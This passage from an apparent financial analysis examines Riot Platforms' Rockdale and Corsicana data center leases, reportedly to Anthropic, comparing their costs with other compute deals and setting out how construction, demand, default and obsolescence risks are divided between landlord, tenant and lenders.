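| Electricity at 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour | $93 million |
| Nvidia racks at $4 million each | $1.2 billion |
| **Total** | **$1.65 billion** |
| **Total per megawatt** | **$8.6 million** |

At $3 million to $5 million a rack, the total would be $7.1 million to $10.2 million per megawatt. These figures exclude networking, storage, repairs and the staff who run the computers, so the real saving over Volta would be smaller. Volta's newer chips may also do more work per megawatt. Even so, the gap is wide enough to explain why Anthropic would take on the extra work of equipping a building.

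Another reason to lease from Riot is control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, but they also invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders. Riot doesn't develop AI models, so it has neither conflict.

#### Short-term rental

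Some reports call Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX an xAI deal because SpaceX owns xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion through May 2029. The agreement is legally a cloud contract, but Anthropic could leave with three months' notice, paying about $3.75 billion for those months at the full rate. Anthropic may therefore be less firmly committed to the SpaceX deal than to the $9.1 billion Riot lease, assuming the lease has no similar exit.

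SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic can't count on having the computers in 2028. SpaceX also develops its own AI models and described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. If SpaceX needed that capacity back, Anthropic would have three months to replace it.

The advantage of the deal was speed, because SpaceX already had the chips running. It increased Anthropic's capacity in May and June 2026, within weeks of the agreement. Anthropic has since bought much more from SpaceX. Forlini reports that the agreements the two companies signed between May and October were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

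#### Building leases

TeraWulf's lease in Hawesville, Kentucky, is very similar to Riot's. It also runs for 20 years, comes directly from a former bitcoin mining specialist, and is due to be backed by an investment-grade company. TeraWulf expects to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TeraWulf named Anthropic as its tenant, so the similarities make Bloomberg's report about Rockdale a little more believable.

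The price is almost the same too:

| | TeraWulf, Kentucky | Riot, Rockdale |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT capacity | 401 megawatts | 191 megawatts |
| Rent over 20 years | About $19 billion | About $9.1 billion |
| Average rent per megawatt per year | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Landlord's building cost per megawatt | $7.5–10 million | $11–12 million |

TeraWulf's building cost comes from SiliconANGLE, which reported that the company planned to invest $3 billion to $4 billion. Riot is therefore spending more per megawatt for about the same average rent. Anthropic may be getting a better-equipped building at Rockdale, or Riot may face higher construction costs. The two landlords' estimates may also include different things.

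Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct. The company leases chips and puts them in dedicated data centers that other companies operate for it. The first of these opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, which describes Anthropic's strategy as securing buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Rockdale fits that strategy because Anthropic can commit to the power now and choose the chips closer to delivery.

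Riot also has competition as a landlord. Anthropic, the asset manager Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC announced a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, on 10 August 2026, the same day Riot announced its lease. According to Macquarie (2026), Theseus will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements, starting mainly in the United States. If Theseus can build them quickly, Anthropic will have less need to lease from former miners.

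### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 as it prepared to list its shares. Its revenue had grown from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026, and the second quarter of 2026 had brought in $11.6 billion. But it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic blamed its $567 million third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than similar computing under multi-year contracts. It also cited $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

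Short-term computing was the larger expense, but it did not cause the loss on its own. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It would also have broken even if the short-term computing had cost about 11% less.

Anthropic has not published a list of the contracts behind the $5.0 billion. The original SpaceX agreement could account for up to 75% of it, since it costs $3.75 billion a quarter and either side can end it on short notice. But Anthropic may classify that agreement as a multi-year contract because it runs to 2029.

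Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centers open. Rockdale can provide only a modest share of that capacity. At Volta's price, $5.0 billion a quarter would pay for about 1,600 megawatts, more than eight times Rockdale's capacity. The short-term contracts probably cover fewer megawatts than that because they cost more.

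### The $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic said in early November that it had about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Google's cloud service accounted for about $121.3 billion of that, 13 times the Riot lease. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

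Some October coverage gave much lower figures. Forlini's total was $542 billion to $567 billion, including an estimate for TPUs to be supplied between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic had left its overall total blank in its first filing, and reporters combined different parts of it. The November figures are more complete.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It expects a total of $451.6 billion to come due by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, though not nearly as fast as it did in 2026.

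Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion.

The Riot lease adds little to the near-term pressure, because no rent is due until Riot delivers the first space in December 2027. With the 3% escalator estimated from Riot's figures, Anthropic would pay about $950 million by the end of 2030. That is about a tenth of the lease's total rent, while about half of Anthropic's total commitments fall due by then. The first full year's rent, about $339 million, is less than two days of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

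### Does the total include the Riot lease?

Anthropic's reported commitments probably include the Riot lease, if Anthropic is the tenant, but the published figures don't confirm this. Global Data Center Hub reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. Riot announced its lease six weeks later, so that figure probably leaves it out. After June, Anthropic added about $245 billion of obligations through new and amended agreements, which would include the Riot lease. The November totals cover agreements in force at the end of September as well as later ones, so they should also include it.

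Anthropic's remaining commitments could include the Riot lease, even though the lease runs until June 2048 and Anthropic expects to pay almost all of those commitments between 2031 and 2045. The rent due after 2045 would be only about $1.5 billion, which is less than 0.2% of the total.

For now, the lease would appear only in the notes to Anthropic's accounts. Under US accounting rules, a tenant adds a lease to its balance sheet when the landlord makes the space available, which at Rockdale should happen in two stages. Anthropic would then record the present value of the rent as a debt and its right to use the building as an asset. At a 7% discount rate, the debt would be about $4.5 billion in mid-2028. That excludes rent for the two five-year extensions, which would count only if Anthropic was reasonably certain to use them.

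Anthropic has also publicly committed to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, including the cost of grid equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub. It would be hard to work out what Anthropic owed for Rockdale, since any effect on prices would be spread across most of Texas.

### Too late for the shortage of 2026

Riot is due to hand over the first 96 megawatts at Rockdale at the end of 2027, too late to help with the shortage that made Anthropic rent expensive computers in 2026. Anthropic would then have to install and test its own computers before customers could use them, unless Riot let it start that work earlier. If Anthropic kept spending $5.0 billion a quarter on short-term computing, it would spend about $25 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2027.

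Several other sites are due to open at around the same time:

| Capacity | When Anthropic gets it |
|---|---|
| SpaceX, original agreement | From May 2026 |
| Google TPUs through Broadcom, about 3,500 megawatts | 2027 to 2031 |
| TeraWulf in Kentucky, 401 megawatts | Second half of 2027 to early 2028 |
| **Riot at Rockdale, 191 megawatts** | **December 2027 to June 2028** |

Riot's Corsicana site would add 910 megawatts over roughly the same period if Anthropic is the tenant there too. Rockdale is therefore a small part of Anthropic's expansion. It may house some of the 3,500 megawatts of TPUs rather than add to that total, since Anthropic will need buildings for those chips.

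Anthropic has to order this capacity long before it knows how much it will need. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that buying too little computing could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. EconoTimes reports that Amodei described planning around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what the company thought possible. But Anthropic has told investors that it has underestimated its computing needs before.

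Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for much of its computing. If demand were weak in 2028, Anthropic could give SpaceX notice under the original agreement and move the work to Rockdale. If demand were still growing quickly, it could keep both.

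## Who bears the risk, and how the Corsicana lease divides it differently

At Rockdale, Riot loses first if the building is late or costs too much, and the AI lab loses first if it needs less capacity or the building's design no longer suits its chips. If the lab cannot pay, the loss falls on any guarantor Riot has found, then on Riot, and finally on Riot's lenders. The Corsicana lease of November 2026 moves most running costs and the risk of an outdated building to the tenant, but it makes Riot depend on one company for almost all its rent.

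Who bears the risk depends partly on any clauses about early termination, subletting and penalties for late delivery. Riot Platforms gave investors the Rockdale lease's price, term, delivery dates and financing plan, but its prepared remarks did not mention these subjects. US rules usually require a listed company to file a contract this important, though it may black out sensitive terms, so Riot's filings are the best place to look for these clauses. Common practice in data center leases gives some idea of what they might contain.

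### If the building is late or over budget

Riot is the first to pay for a cost overrun. Its estimate includes a contingency reserve, but once that is spent, Riot has to find the money itself unless Yates Construction has agreed to a maximum price. Lenders don't usually increase a loan just because costs have risen.

At a 7% discount rate, the rent is worth $1.3 billion to $2.0 billion more than the running and construction costs combined, so construction costs would have to rise by more than half to wipe out that difference. A much smaller overrun would leave Riot short of cash, because it has already sold most of its bitcoin. The bitcoin it had left at the end of September was worth slightly less than a 10% overrun at Rockdale would cost.

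If Riot ran out of money during construction, who lost money next would depend on when it happened. The tenant has provided security for Morgan Stanley's interim loan, so it would lose money before the bank does. Once a long-term loan replaces that one, the new lenders would have a claim on a half-finished building. The guarantor would owe nothing, because no rent would be due yet. A tenant that badly needed the space might pay to finish the building.

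A delay could cost the tenant more than it costs Riot. Based on the estimated first-year rent, Riot would miss out on about $28 million for each month the whole building was late. The tenant's loss depends on whether it already has the chips:

- If it had begun paying for a full set of Nvidia racks, at an estimated $1.2 billion a year, they would sit idle at a cost of about $100 million a month.
- If it had no chips yet and bought cloud computing instead, at the price reported for Anthropic's Volta contract, it would pay about $62 million a month more than Rockdale would have cost to run.

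If the lease gave the tenant one day of free rent for each day of delay, the credit would be worth about $28 million a month, much less than either loss.

### If the tenant needs less capacity

Under the Corsicana lease, the tenant bears the first loss if it needs less computing than it expected. Riot describes the payment as base rent and has not linked it to how much computing the tenant does. The tenant would save most of the electricity bill by leaving the building idle, but it would still owe about $339 million in rent in the first full year.

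If Anthropic no longer needed the building after five years, it would have paid about $1.8 billion and would still owe $7.3 billion, then worth about $4.3 billion at a 7% discount rate. Riot would have little reason to release Anthropic from the lease for much less than $4.3 billion unless another tenant was waiting.

If the lab could sublet at 30% below its own rent, it would lose about $120 million in the sixth year instead of the full $393 million. Most commercial leases require the landlord's consent to a sublease and keep the original tenant responsible for the rent, so Riot would lose nothing as long as the lab stayed solvent.

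A right to terminate early would move much of this risk to Riot. If the tenant could leave after ten years, Riot could count on only about $3.9 billion of the $9.1 billion. But lenders would be unlikely to provide 80% to 90% of the building's cost if the tenant could leave in the early years without a large payment. Riot's financing plan therefore suggests that the lease doesn't allow this, at least until the tenant has paid enough rent to cover most of the debt.

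Riot bears the risk of weak demand after 2048, when the tenant can decline to extend the lease. If the tenant leaves, Riot would have an old building, though one with a valuable power connection.

### If the tenant cannot pay

If the tenant is Anthropic, its large cash reserves make a default unlikely in the first few years, but the lease runs until 2048. After a missed payment, Riot would draw on any security the tenant had provided and then on the guarantor. If the backstop covers only the planned loan, it would mainly protect the lenders.

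Without a backstop, Riot would need a new tenant quickly. The new tenant's rent would have to be $213 million to $247 million a year, or 63% to 73% of the first year's rent, to cover the running costs and the payments on a $1.9 billion loan at 7%. If the tenant paid less, Riot would have to make up the difference or default on the loan.

That works out to $1.1 million to $1.3 million per megawatt. AMD pays an average of about $1.3 million for much simpler space, so the lenders look fairly safe in a normal market. But an AI lab is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and other landlords would then be looking for tenants too. Riot would owe about $15 million in loan payments for each month the building stood empty.

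Bankruptcy would not necessarily end the lease. A bankrupt AI lab that kept serving customers would still need computers and would have to keep paying rent on the buildings it used. It would be most likely to give up sites that cost more than the market rate. Whoever had financed the chips at Rockdale would also have a reason to keep the building open, since moving more than 1,200 racks would be slow and expensive.

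### If newer chips outgrow the building

Riot is building to the tenant's specifications, so the tenant takes most of the risk that those specifications become outdated over several generations of chips.

Suppose a future rack draws 600 kilowatts instead of 140. The building could then power about 290 racks instead of 1,228. It would still have enough electricity overall, but the cables and cooling pipes would have to serve more than four times as much computing in each spot, and much of the floor would be empty.

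A landlord usually promises only the power and cooling set out in the lease, and the tenant pays for later upgrades. A refit costing a fifth as much as the original building would come to about $440 million, less than a tenth of the estimated $4.9 billion for one generation of Nvidia racks. The tenant would probably pay for the work, and it might also have to close halls during the refit while still paying rent on them.

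Riot keeps some of the risk. It will probably run much of the building's equipment, so it may have to replace batteries, pumps and chillers before 2048. Net operating income normally excludes the cost of such major replacements. An outdated design would also make the building harder to lease again after a default.

### The Corsicana lease

Riot announced the Corsicana lease on 4 November 2026 with its third-quarter results. 品傳媒, summarizing Riot's release, says the tenant is the same unnamed AI lab that leased Rockdale. That fits Les's comment in August that the Rockdale lease was the start of "a long and significant partnership". If Bloomberg is right about Rockdale, Anthropic is the tenant at both sites.

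| | Rockdale | Corsicana |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT capacity | 191 megawatts | 910 megawatts |
| Initial term | 20 years | 15 years |
| Rent over initial term | $9.1 billion | About $28 billion |
| Rent with both extensions | $16.1 billion | About $54 billion |
| Average rent per year | $457 million | About $1.8 billion |
| Share of rent Riot keeps as NOI | 80–90% | About 99% |
| Construction cost | $2.1–2.3 billion | About $5.5 billion |
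| Riot's own contribution | $210–460 million | About $1.8 billion |

The lease covers 332 acres and is "triple-net", which means the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The tenant must start paying for each phase no later than 60 days after Riot hands over the site with power. The tenant also pays for all 910 megawatts, however much it uses.

That last term matters because 910 megawatts may be hard to reach. Riot's August plan for the site allowed for only 756. Unless Riot has since secured more than 1,000 megawatts of utility power, a 910-megawatt load leaves 90 megawatts for cooling and electrical losses, down from 244 in the August plan. The tenant must be counting on a very efficient design. If it could run only 756 megawatts, it would pay about $300 million a year for capacity it couldn't use.

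Riot had also planned to do more of the building itself. In August, Les still expected to deliver complete build-to-suit data centers at Corsicana. At Rockdale's cost per megawatt, 756 megawatts would have cost $8.3 billion to $9.1 billion, and Riot's 10% to 20% share would have been $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion. Under the new lease, Riot builds and borrows less but contributes at least as much of its own money.

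Investors liked the deal. Moadel (2026), in *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease*, reports that Riot's shares rose 20%, while two other miners, Cipher Digital and MARA, fell 13% and 5%. 品傳媒 reports that Riot rose about 15%, to $16.10, in morning trading. A 15% rise would have added roughly $780 million to Riot's value, less than half the after-hours gain in August, though investors already knew about the letter of intent. At $16.10, the shares were still about 17% below their closing price before Riot announced the Rockdale lease.

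### Who pays for construction at Corsicana

Riot is due to put in $2 million per megawatt. The other $4 million per megawatt, about $3.6 billion in all, is due to come from non-recourse project loans. If the borrower defaults on such a loan, lenders can claim the project but not the borrower's other assets. According to 品傳媒, the tenant will repay the loans in stages. If Riot can't arrange them, the tenant must provide the money and recover it through credits against its rent.

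The rent credits make it less clear that the tenant is really paying, because a tenant that gets its money back through lower rent has in effect lent it to Riot. Recovering $3.6 billion would take about 13% of the rent over the initial term, or nearly two and a half years of rent at the estimated starting rate.

Riot's expected return also suggests that it will bear the full construction cost in the end. Its 33% yield is roughly $1.8 billion of yearly net operating income divided by the entire $5.5 billion cost. If Riot had counted only its own $1.8 billion contribution to construction, the yield would have been about 100%.

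The tenant therefore takes the risk that loans are unavailable, but it may not end up paying for construction. If Riot eventually pays the full $6 million per megawatt, Corsicana still costs about half as much as Rockdale, but the difference is $5 million to $6 million per megawatt instead of $9 million to $10 million.

### The same failures at Corsicana

| What goes wrong | Who loses first at Rockdale | Who loses first at Corsicana |
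|---|---|---|
| Construction is late | Riot loses rent; the tenant loses computing | Riot before it hands over a site; the tenant afterwards |
| Construction is over budget | Riot | Unclear; depends on the cost-sharing terms |
| The tenant needs less capacity | Tenant | Tenant |
| The tenant cannot pay | Guarantor, if there is one; otherwise Riot | Riot, unless it has a guarantor |
| Chips outgrow the building | Mostly the tenant | Tenant |

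Riot still loses rent if it hands over a site late. The 400 megawatts due in September 2027 should bring in about $55 million a month at first, so each month of delay there would cost Riot about twice as much rent as a month's delay to the whole Rockdale building. After the handover, the tenant bears the risk of delay. If it needed six months beyond the 60-day limit to get its computers running, it would pay about $330 million in rent for a site it couldn't yet use.

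A 10% cost overrun would be about $550 million. Riot might pay none of this upfront if $2 million per megawatt is a fixed limit on its spending, or about $180 million if it has agreed to cover a third of the cost. If the tenant can recover its share through the rent, Riot could eventually pay for the whole overrun.

The tenant bears the risk of **unused capacity** at both sites, but much more money is at stake at Corsicana, where the first full year's rent is probably about $1.5 billion. The Corsicana tenant's commitment is also five years shorter, so Riot will have to persuade it to stay, or find a replacement, in about 2043.

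The division of **default** risk changes the least. Corsicana's lenders should be better protected than Rockdale's, because repaying $3.6 billion over 15 years at 7% would take about $400 million a year, about a quarter of the estimated first-year rent. After those payments, Riot would have about $1.1 billion a year left, enough to recover its own $1.8 billion in less than two years. But if the tenant failed early, Riot could lose more of its own money at Corsicana than at Rockdale.

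The same default would probably affect both sites, because the AI lab leases 1,101 of Riot's 1,151 leased megawatts, or about 96%. In August, Les told investors that having two independent tenants had meaningfully improved the quality of Riot's portfolio, but three months later the second tenant, AMD, accounted for only about 4% of the leased megawatts.

The lease's division of risk benefits Riot most when buildings become outdated. Riot is leasing out powered land, so the tenant would normally have to pay for new cooling or wiring. Land and a power connection age slowly, and Riot could lease them again even if the tenant's building was out of date.

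Riot seems to give up little income in return, since its NOI per megawatt is about the same at both sites. It mainly gives up flexibility, because it has committed the whole Corsicana site to one tenant and can't lease part of it to someone else if rents rise. The extensions further limit its gains, because the tenant would be most likely to use them if the market rate was above the $2.9 million per megawatt a year they would bring in. That comes to about $26 billion over ten years.

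### Relief from the power shortage, or a financial risk?

Bernstein, an investment research firm, argued in July 2026 that deals between bitcoin miners and AI companies are needed to relieve the power shortage. The Bank of England is more worried about how AI companies and their landlords pay for this expansion. Its November Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank warned that these financial links make stress in one area more likely to spread.

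Riot's leases support much of Bernstein's argument. Rockdale already has power, while developers starting a new project in Texas may not find out how much they can have until April 2027 or later. The Corsicana price is even stronger evidence, because the tenant will pay enough to give Riot a 33% yield even though it still has to provide much of the data center itself. If developers could easily get 1,000 megawatts elsewhere, one of them would probably have offered the tenant a lower price.

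But Riot's leases relieve the shortage only for the AI lab, because they move electricity from mining to a less flexible user without adding any generation. It is also hard to show that the deals are necessary without knowing what other sites the lab considered, when they could have opened and what they would have cost.

The financing fits the Bank's description in some ways:

- **Complex.** Riot plans to borrow against AMD's building to pay its share of the AI lab's, and the lab's chips may add another set of lenders. The lease itself is simpler than some, however, because Riot deals directly with the lab.
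- **Circular.** Anthropic uses AMD chips, and AMD's rent would support borrowing for Anthropic's building. This is a weak link, since AMD is not known to be lending to either company or guaranteeing the rent. Google's role at Hut 8's River Bend site is a clearer example, because it backs the lease there while also investing in Anthropic and selling it computing.
- **Opaque.** Riot has not named its tenant, and its executives declined to discuss the backstop, so an investor can't easily tell how many other deals depend on the same companies.

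Riot's borrowing is too small to threaten the financial system by itself. The planned loans for both sites total $5.3 billion to $5.7 billion, less than 2% of the more than $300 billion in bonds that Reuters reported the largest cloud companies were on track to issue in 2026. Riot has also raised much of its own share by selling bitcoin, which adds no debt. The Bank's concern applies more to the many similar loans that rely on a few AI companies, since a default by one of those companies could hurt several landlords and their lenders at once.

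How far that concern applies to Rockdale depends on who the guarantor is. If it is Google, a collapse of Anthropic could leave Google with a failed investment, a lost customer and Rockdale's rent to pay. A guarantor with no other ties to Anthropic would be more likely to remain able to pay Riot.
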